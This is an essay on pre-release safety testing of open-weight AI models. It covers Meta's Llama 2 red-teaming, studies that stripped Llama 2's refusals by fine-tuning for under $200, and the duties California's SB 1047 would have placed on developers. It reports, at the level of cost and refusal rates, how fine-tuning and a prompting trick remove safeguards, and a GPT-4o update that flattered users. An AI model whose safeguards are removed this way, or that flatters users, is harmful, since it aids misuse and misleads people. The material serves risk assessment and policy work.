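# Safety testing of open-weight AI models before release: what developers owe and what the tests can show

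## What publishing the weights changes about safety testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and change the model. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and most of the leading Chinese models. People often call these models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

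Developers of the most capable models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can often correct a mistake in that testing. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back. The debate over open-weight safety therefore focuses on what a developer owes before publication, because afterwards it can warn and advise users but enforce very little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models, depending on the ability. A dangerous ability that developers of closed models report one year may well appear in a downloadable model the next.

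### Hosted and downloaded models

After its main training, a language model will continue almost any text, including text that helps with a crime. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so the released weights include its effects, but anyone who has them can train the model further. Further training on new data, called fine-tuning, costs far less than the original training. Companies use it to adapt a model to legal work or to a neglected language, but it can also remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally erodes them.

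A hosted model, which users reach only through a website, an app or a programming interface, has a second layer of protection called service-side safeguards. These are the filters, monitoring and account bans run by the host. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A downloaded model comes without these safeguards. Only the user sees the requests, and there is no account to close. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, each user decides whether to install it.

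Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer fully withdraw the model if it proves unsafe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could take down its own download page for that model, but the copies people already have would keep working.

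In practice, the distinction between open-weight and closed models is less clear. A cloud company can host an open-weight model and monitor and block customers much as a closed developer would, although a blocked customer can still download the file. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can also override refusals. Not everyone who downloads a large model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even in a compressed form. Renting machines lowers that barrier, and small models run on a personal computer.

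### Three questions a test may ask

Red-teaming means testing a model by acting as an adversary who tries to make it do harm. For an open-weight model, it can answer three different questions, and reports of "extensive red-teaming" often don't make clear which one the testers asked.

One kind of safety test measures how the model behaves as shipped. Testers send it harmful requests and count how often it complies. The result is informative about ordinary users, who will mostly run the model unmodified, but it is a poor guide to determined attackers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests that vary only the input leave out what an attacker with the weights can do to the model itself.

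Testers also measure how easily a model's safeguards can be removed. They try to remove its refusals and record the effort this takes in training examples, computing time or money. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them laborious.

To find out what the model can do without safeguards, the developer builds a safeguard-removed version, a copy that no longer refuses, and measures how well it performs harmful tasks. The developer can also train the copy to be better at those tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

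For severe misuse, this last question matters most. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request but, without its refusals, could guide a novice through making a weapon. A second model refuses nothing but can provide no more information than a school textbook. A test of the models as shipped would rate the first as safer to publish, although the second is safer with respect to severe misuse. One capable group succeeding once is enough to cause a catastrophe, so a good average over millions of ordinary conversations provides little reassurance.

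Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four types: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. Someone in the more capable groups can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without repeating the work. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

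The difficulty of removing a model's safeguards would matter a great deal if removal cost more than any plausible attacker could spend. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, which limits the direct threat to fairly well-resourced groups. That is a reason to measure the cost of removal, but it hardly justifies skipping tests of what the model can do without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten leading families of open language models from 2025, one from each of the organisations with the most downloads, and found tests on tampered versions reported for only one of them, gpt-oss. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

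### The attacker

A red-team test becomes scientific when others can see its assumptions and repeat it. That requires a description of the assumed attacker's skills and budget, a list of the modified versions of the model to test, tasks with a baseline for comparing scores, a decision threshold fixed in advance, and a check by outsiders.

Developers have been vague about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by April 2026. Magic, a small coding-model company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly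 not published a safety policy.

Zhang's remedy is a form that the developer fills in before designing the test. It covers six attributes, each on a scale of four or five tiers. The table gives the ends of each scale and two profiles that Zhang works through.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts through existing interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
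| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under 1,000 dollars | Over 10 million dollars | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

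The two profiles need different tests. The researcher already knows microbiology, so a quiz on it would measure knowledge the researcher does not need from the model. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, with trained biologists playing the researcher. The criminals know AI tools but little about their targets, so a better test for them would measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions.

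The scheme has minor flaws. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for technical sophistication, which the form defines as someone who runs their own copy of a model, but describes a person with little experience beyond consumer chat interfaces, which is the first tier. The tiers for time are based partly on how long terrorists planned their attacks and partly on how long hackers stayed in a network before detection. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation.

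On Zhang's scale, altering weights directly takes the fourth tier of technical skill, which neither profile reaches. But once the weights are public, an attacker fitting either profile could download a version that someone more skilled had altered. Testers will underestimate the danger if they give the imagined attacker only the modifications that attacker could make alone, so they should provide the best modified version that anyone might plausibly have published.

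An attacker's budget also matters. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost under $50,000. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs between $1 million and $10 million, which few plotters could pay themselves. Zhang also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text. This suggests that tests with tight limits on text have underestimated what a patient attacker can do.

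### Versions, tasks and thresholds

After deciding which attacker to consider, the tester lists the versions of the model to try. Tse and colleagues describe what is being tested as a whole distribution of possible variants. Most research so far has focused on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues note that pruning a model, compressing it or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. The list should also cover the tools an attacker would attach, such as web search or software that lets the model act over many steps. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into drawing out the most a model can do, so a careful report gives the effort spent on each version along with its score.

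Testers then measure each version in one or more of three common ways. Automated tests give the model fixed questions or tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by doctoral-level virologists. Such tests are easy to repeat, which helps when there are many versions to compare, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of a real attempt. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model at length and judge how useful its help would be. This is closer to real use, but the outcome depends on who the specialists are and what they have to work with.

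Human uplift trials are designed like drug trials. One group works with the model, a control group works without it, and the difference between their results estimates what the model adds. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search. Such a trial comes closest to measuring what matters because it tests people and model together. But it is slow, and its result may not apply to people with other skills or more time.

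A raw score means little without baselines. If a modified model answers 45% of the virology questions, it helps to know what human experts score and what the models already available score. These comparisons feed into marginal risk, the standard that most open-weight developers and many of their critics accept:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model openly adds to what already exists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, sets out the method in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, the risk that exists without open models, the defences already in place, the evidence that the release adds risk, the difficulty of defending against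 the added risk, and the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the research of the time and found that research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The comparison depends heavily on the second term, the world without the release. An open model that is no more capable than a closed one adds nothing only if attackers can get the closed model's help despite its filters and bans. If those safeguards work even moderately well, an open model that complies with every request adds something even though the two models score the same. Comparison with another open model is fairer, since attackers already have that one, but it can hide an increase that builds up over several releases. Suppose a group's chance of completing some harmful project is 10% with existing tools, and each of five successive open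 releases adds two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully show that its release changed little compared with the one before, even though the chance has doubled to 20%. Tse and colleagues take this warning about small increments from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

The decision threshold is the score or finding at which the developer will hold back the weights or release them only to selected users. The developer has to set it before seeing the results, just as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, because somebody who has already seen a score of 58 will find good arguments for a threshold of 60. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need lower thresholds than hosted ones, because monitoring and bans reduce the risk of a hosted model and nothing does so for a downloaded one. They do not specify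 how much lower. They recommend a "holistic judgment" that also considers how well society can withstand the harm, but unless the developer writes that judgment down beforehand, it can easily be adjusted to fit the results.

Outsiders should then check the developer's testing. Zhang proposes that an independent body verify that the developer's policy describes its attackers on all six attributes and that the tests matched this description. The body would also keep a public register, with the attacker profiles dated before the test results. Tse and colleagues add that auditors of an open-weight model need access to its weights and internal states, because they cannot try modifications through a chat window. Any auditor has this access once the weights are published, but the developer has to grant it earlier if the audit is to inform the decision to release them.

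### Why a passed test gives only a lower bound

Even a test with all these parts has a limit that follows from simple logic. Call M the set of all modifications that anyone could make to the model, and T the few that the testers tried. Give each modified version a score for harmful ability. Everything in T is also in M, so

best score in T ≤ best score in M

The testers want to know the right side, but they know only the left, which shows that the right side is at least as large.

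In a hypothetical case, a developer decides in advance to withhold the weights if any modified version scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous ability. The testers build three versions, which score 40, 46 and 51. These results show that the model can reach at least 51 and that three modifications, made with a particular amount of skill and money, stayed below 60, but not that every modification would. The nine points between 51 and 60 are the distance from the best attempt so far to the threshold. They are not a safety margin, because the best possible attempt may score 60 or more. A single version scoring 62 would have been enough to withhold the weights, whatever the other versions scored.

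The pattern of the scores can still be informative. Suppose each of the three versions took more effort than the last. The gains were six points and then five, and if they kept shrinking by one point each time, the next scores would be 55, 58 and 60, which crosses the line on the sixth attempt. A reader could reasonably be more reassured by scores of 50, 51 and 51 for the same rising effort, though an untried method might still do better. The scores also have measurement error. On a test of 322 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score of 51% a margin of about five and a half points either way.

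Che and colleagues make the same argument about prompts. There are far more possible inputs of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all, and the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. They propose borrowing from engineering, where builders test a structure under loads well beyond what it will bear in use. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because outsiders can usually only send it prompts, while the developer can alter its weights. In their experiments, fine-tuning drew out more suppressed ability than the best prompts did, so the developer can use the model's score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts will achieve.

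The analogy with a builder's load test is weaker for an open-weight model, because the attacker can alter the weights too. Simulated tampering gives a higher lower bound on worst-case behaviour, which is valuable, but it does not give an upper bound, although Tse and colleagues write that it provides "tighter upper bounds". The closest equivalent to the builder's extra load is outspending the attacker. If the stated attacker has 50,000 dollars and a month, the developer can give its own experts a million dollars and three months. If those experts fail, the attacker is less likely to succeed, though their success would not prove that the attacker could match it. But the estimate covers only the methods known at the time of the test, and the attacker can keep the weights for years while methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

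*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told a committee of the country's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang, who quotes the remark, still wants developers to test. Developers can keep the weights private in response to a dangerous result only if they get that result before publication.

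## Meta's Llama 2: testing refusals that users could remove

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within days someone had posted the model's full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them, and Meta could not make them private again.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They asked what Meta had done before the release to assess how likely the weights were to spread and what would follow if they did. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights and letting researchers use the model through an interface, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish.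 As evidence that Meta had taken little care, they pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to write.

The senators acknowledged that outside experts can find and fix more flaws when they have the whole model, and that closed AI could strengthen the dominance of a few large firms. Even so, experts told the technology news site VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond restating Meta's commitment to open science. A month later Meta published Llama 2, this time with a long account of its safety testing.

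### Meta's red-teaming

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model, which had only the main training, and as Llama 2-Chat, which Meta also trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the model to refuse. Annotators first wrote requests meant to provoke harmful answers, together with the safe answers the model should give. After a few thousand of these, they instead compared several of the model's own answers and picked the safest. Meta trained a second model to predict their choices and used its scores to train the chat model further.

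Red-teamers then looked for requests that the model still failed to refuse. Meta recruited more than 350 people from its employees, contract workers and outside vendors. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and ethics, as well as software engineers and creative writers. The published list, which may be incomplete, includes no biologists or chemists. The testers sought help with crimes such as human trafficking and probed for sexual content, privacy violations and unqualified medical or financial advice. Meta ran separate tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues report only that the findings from these tests "were marginal and were mitigated."

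Each tester worked in a small team focused on one kind of harm or one style of attack, and rated the risk of every conversation on a five-point scale. Meta trained the model on these conversations and then tested it again. Over several months, this corrected problems in early versions, which would, for example, call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway.

To track progress, Meta calculated how often testers succeeded:

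violation rate = prompts that drew a violating answer ÷ person-hours of testing

For the 7B model, the rate fell over several rounds from 1.8 to 0.45 successful prompts per tester per hour, or from about one every 33 minutes to about one every two and a quarter hours. That is a large improvement, although 350 people working at the lower rate would still find nearly 160 such prompts in an hour. The rate also falls when testers run out of ideas, so Meta retested each new version with the prompts that had worked on earlier ones. On average, the new versions rejected 90% of them. But Meta had used data from the same exercises in training, so this check shows little about prompts that nobody had yet thought of.

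Meta assembled about 2,000 adversarial prompts to test the finished models and had three people rate each answer. Llama 2-Chat broke the rules about as often as, or less often than, the other open and closed models in the comparison. Touvron and colleagues caution that the rules probably favoured their own model. A model can also get a low violation rate by writing very little. Falcon, a rival open model, had a violation rate of around 4%, as did a 34B version of Llama 2-Chat, but Falcon usually answered in a sentence or two and raters found it much less helpful.

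Meta held back the 34B version because it had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently. It also warned that its testing "has not — and could not — cover all scenarios", and told anyone building an application on Llama 2-Chat to run their own safety tests.

### Removing the refusals for under $200

Outside researchers soon reported removing nearly all of the refusals for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) modified the model with LoRA, a common low-cost form of fine-tuning. The original 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the modified copy refused 5 (0.6%). The copy kept its general ability, scoring 63% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, compared with 62% for the original.

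The same three researchers worked with Pranav Gade to remove refusals from the 13B model, again for under $200 (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023, *BadLlama*). On a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, refusals fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero when the model had three attempts at each. The modified model performed about as well as the original on eight general benchmarks, though slightly worse on most of them. Gade and colleagues put the computing cost of training Meta's 13B model at roughly $550,000, so removing its refusals cost less than 0.04% of that.

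The 520 instructions were a rough measure because 24 of them were slight variations on how to build a bomb, and the researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". They therefore wrote the more varied set of 783 requests and, for the 13B model, hired three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. This better test gave much the same result, with the modified copy complying with 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of requests for hate speech.

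Neither team published its modified model, its training data or its exact method, but other developers had already released models of this kind. Gade and colleagues found unrestricted versions of Llama 2 and other open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. The top-ranked unrestricted version of the 13B model refused only 13% of the 520 instructions, and anyone could download it without technical skill or spending $200.

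Another group, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), found a similar weakness in closed models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they largely removed the refusals of the 7B Llama 2-Chat with at most 100 training examples. They did the same to OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. In a policy brief on these results, Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at the university, warned policymakers that no existing countermeasure was certain to work.

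Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, so the company could change its service or screen the data that customers uploaded. Meta could do neither for the copies of Llama 2 that people already had.

### What Meta had and had not measured

Meta's red-teamers measured how Llama 2-Chat behaves as shipped, and the outside researchers measured the cost of removing its refusals. Both findings can be true because the refusals Meta tested were removable, so these results do not show that Meta's testing was careless. More testers and more months would have made the shipped model harder to trick but would have done little to raise the $200 cost of removing its refusals.

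Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple prompting trick on the unmodified chat models, and refusals dropped from nearly all requests to between 35% and 55%. This finding does count against Meta's tests, because the attack needs no retraining and so falls within what Meta had set out to test.

Meta is also open to criticism because, as Lermen and colleagues point out, the Llama 2 paper describes the red-teaming in detail but does not discuss people who would fine-tune the model to misuse it. Meta had good reason to expect them. Its own guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning for custom products, and Stanford researchers had already built a chatbot called Alpaca by fine-tuning the first LLaMA.

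Meta also published the base models, which had no refusal training, so an attacker did not need to remove any refusals. Touvron and colleagues told users to take extra precautions with these models. Fine-tuning the chat version gave an attacker a more convenient model, a polished assistant that follows instructions and almost never refuses.

Nobody established how much harm a Llama 2 without refusals could help someone do. A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines requests. Gade and colleagues also had a person rate how useful the modified model's answers were, and the ratings fell between moderately and very helpful, but an answer can look useful and still fail in practice. They wrote that the full extent of the harm Llama 2 could cause was unknown, while Lermen and colleagues considered the misuse risks of models at that time limited. Meta's weapons tests might have settled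 more if Meta had reported them fully. Removing the refusals changed little if "marginal" meant that the model contained little knowledge about weapons. But if it contained more and Meta had "mitigated" this by training the model to decline, anyone with $200 could undo the mitigation.

### The last party able to withhold the model

Both papers on removing Llama 2's refusals end by advising developers to assess the risks from fine-tuning before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The senators had also asked the developer about the period before release. The reasoning is much the same in each case. Until the weights are published, one identifiable company holds them and can test them, delay release or decide against it. Thousands of people, many of them anonymous, have copies afterwards, and the few who intend harm are the least likely to follow rules. A duty that takes effect only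 after publication therefore falls on people whom a regulator may be unable to find.

By then, governments were asking for pre-release testing, though without special attention to open weights. On 21 July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). In the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope. The tests were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication and harms to society such as discrimination. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations.

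The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4. Llama 2 almost certainly fell outside that scope, since its 70B version scored 68.9% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%. Meta could therefore sign the commitments and publish Llama 2 in the same month without conflict.

The text does not mention deliberately publishing weights. The companies agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and disloyal employees, and to store them in a way that reduces the risk of unauthorized release. A company that chose to publish its weights took on no further duty to test modified copies or meet a stricter standard. The omission is odd, because a thief and a downloader get the same file and can change it in the same ways. The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws after release, which helps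 most when the developer can still correct the model that everyone uses. In 2024, California legislators tried to go further with SB 1047, a bill whose duties covered some modified copies.

### Responsibility after release

Defenders of open weights reply that many people besides the developer make decisions that cause or prevent harm. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, makes this argument at length. A model developer controls training, testing and release. A site such as Hugging Face controls what it displays about a model's origin, which checks it runs on uploaded files and who may download them. A company that builds the model into a product decides what data and tools the product can reach and when a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with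 road safety, where separate rules apply to carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

The reply is convincing for many ordinary harms. If a company connects a model to its customer database and the model deletes the records, the company chose to allow deletion without approval. Meta could not have prevented that by red-teaming Llama 2, so it made sense to tell application builders to run their own tests. A hosting site can also make a version with its safeguards removed harder to find, although the LLaMA leak suggests this achieves little once the file is on a network that no company runs.

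The argument is much weaker for severe misuse. Someone who runs a modified model at home to build a weapon is the host, the product builder and the user, so there is no separate host or product builder who might stop the harm. Buytaert accepts this, writing that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control." Buytaert would let a government block publication only if there were clear evidence that the release would make such harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or website. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but expected one eventually.

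The two sides therefore disagree less about testing than about withholding models. Buytaert also makes developers responsible for testing and release decisions, and the first of the two conditions depends on evidence about what a model can do without its refusals. Before release, only the developer and people it gives access to can produce that evidence. Meta's 350 red-teamers could not have produced it because they tested the model as shipped, with its refusals in place.

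### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta still publishes weights, but no longer for every leading model at launch. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In an essay that summer, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions. But when Meta launched the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it declined to say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

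On 15 October Meta published the weights of the previous version, 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that it runs on two desktop computers. Meta gave it additional safety training because the weights would be public. Meta also evaluated the model for the most severe risks under a company framework that sets thresholds for release, and announced that the model had met them. The Llama 2 paper describes no equivalent step.

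Meta's announcement calls the safeguards strong but gives no results for copies with the safeguards removed. Researchers have been trying since 2023 to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with limited success. Muse Spark Open came with ready-made support for further training, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains, so developers could start modifying it the day it was released.

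## California's SB 1047: a duty that reached modified copies

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have written into California law much of what the leading companies had promised the White House. It would have gone further on one point by requiring the developer of a very large model to consider, before release, what other people might turn the model into. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

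### What the bill required before release

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. The computing threshold was high for its time. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then the most powerful open-weight model, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

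The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

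Before starting to train a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which it had to publish with limited redactions. The protocol had to set out how to test both the model and its derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions. It also had to explain in detail how the tests dealt with changes made after training, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards against misuse. Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 would hardly have met this requirement, because it tested the model only with its refusals in place.

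The bill required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

The bill did not specify the tests, the attacker or the score at which a developer should withhold a model, so much depended on "reasonable care", the negligence-law standard of the precautions a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A court could have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. Under the last factor, one developer's thorough tests of modified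 copies would have made rivals that skipped them look careless, but if no developer ran such tests, each could have argued in its defence that the others hadn't either.

The state's attorney general could seek penalties only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, on top of damages. Earlier drafts had allowed penalties for negligent practices before any harm occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the AI company Anthropic asked for the change and argues that it significantly weakened the bill's protection. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop.

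The shutdown provision alarmed open-model developers most, because they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The June version limited the duty to copies the developer controlled when it referred to derivatives, but not when it referred to "a covered model", so critics had some reason to read it more broadly. The August amendments removed the ambiguity, and the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. For an open-weight model, the shutdown duty therefore gave no protection against copies already downloaded, and nearly all the bill's protection had to come from what the developer did before release.

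### When a modified copy became someone else's responsibility

If the original developer is responsible for modified copies, the law must define how much a copy can change before responsibility shifts to the person who modified it. California's legislators changed that threshold three times in about three months.

| Version in 2024 | When responsibility for a fine-tuned copy passed to the modifier | What the developer owed |
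|---|---|---|
| Senate version, May | Never | Reasonable assurance |
| Text in early June | Above 25% of the original training compute | Reasonable assurance |
| Assembly committee version, late June | At 3 × 10^25 operations | Reasonable assurance |
| Final version, August | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | Reasonable care |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, doubted that the June threshold could work. Under that threshold, the original developer of a model just large enough for the bill to cover stayed responsible for its safety through further training equal to nearly a third of the original. The committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee this. It compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that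 fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the training data. The committee kept the threshold but gave a new state body the power to adjust it as evidence came in.

In August the sponsors added the $10 million floor, which no agency could change. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the floor as protection for people who build on open models, because anyone who spent less would have no obligations under the bill. The bill covered a modifier only if they met both the $10 million floor and the computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Understanding AI put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so reaching the computing threshold would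 at first have cost about $30 million. The $10 million floor would have decided cases only after computing prices had fallen by two-thirds.

Either figure far exceeds the cost of removing a model's refusals. Gade and colleagues had removed Llama 2's for under $200, less than a fifty-thousandth of the floor. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for almost every version with its safeguards removed that an individual or small group could make.

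### A stranger's $50,000 fine-tune

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model, adds refusal training and publishes the weights. A year later a stranger spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes the refusals and improves the model's knowledge of microbiology. The stranger then uses this version to help make a weapon that causes mass casualties.

The stranger commits serious crimes under other laws but has no duties under SB 1047, having spent far too little to count as a developer. The original developer had to foresee that people would fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and add dangerous knowledge, which was hardly surprising by 2024. It also had to take reasonable care to find out what the modified model could do. It did not have to foresee this particular person or plot.

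The outcome would then depend on the developer's testing. If it had tested the model only as shipped, it would have had trouble showing reasonable care. If it had built its own modified versions, found that they gave dangerous help and published the weights anyway, it would probably have broken the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The hardest case is a developer that gave skilled testers a generous budget and published after they found no dangerous ability, only for the stranger to use a method that nobody knew about when the model was released. The testers' best result was only a lower bound on what modification could achieve, and the stranger exceeded it. But reasonable care is a standard for conduct, so this developer would have had a good defence despite the harm.

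The attorney general would also have had to show that the developer's model materially enabled the harm. Calvin explains that it did not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. If the model did enable the harm and the developer had been careless, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $15 million, and damages for mass casualties would presumably have been far larger.

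The final text, however, defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the stranger's $50,000 version and other low-cost tampering for which Calvin's account holds the original developer responsible. It looks like a drafting error, since the June version had set only the upper limit on operations, and the August amendments added the same phrase about cost to two definitions when only one needed it. The developer's lawyers would certainly have raised the point, but the developer would probably still have had a duty to address such tampering. Its protocol had to cover post-training modifications of the original model, whatever they cost, and critical harms included those that releasing the original had materially enabled.

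### Whether a developer can test for later uses

Opponents argued that developers cannot know what others will do with a general-purpose tool. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that no developer can predict every use of a model and that liability for misuse would make developers defensive. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. Meta complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

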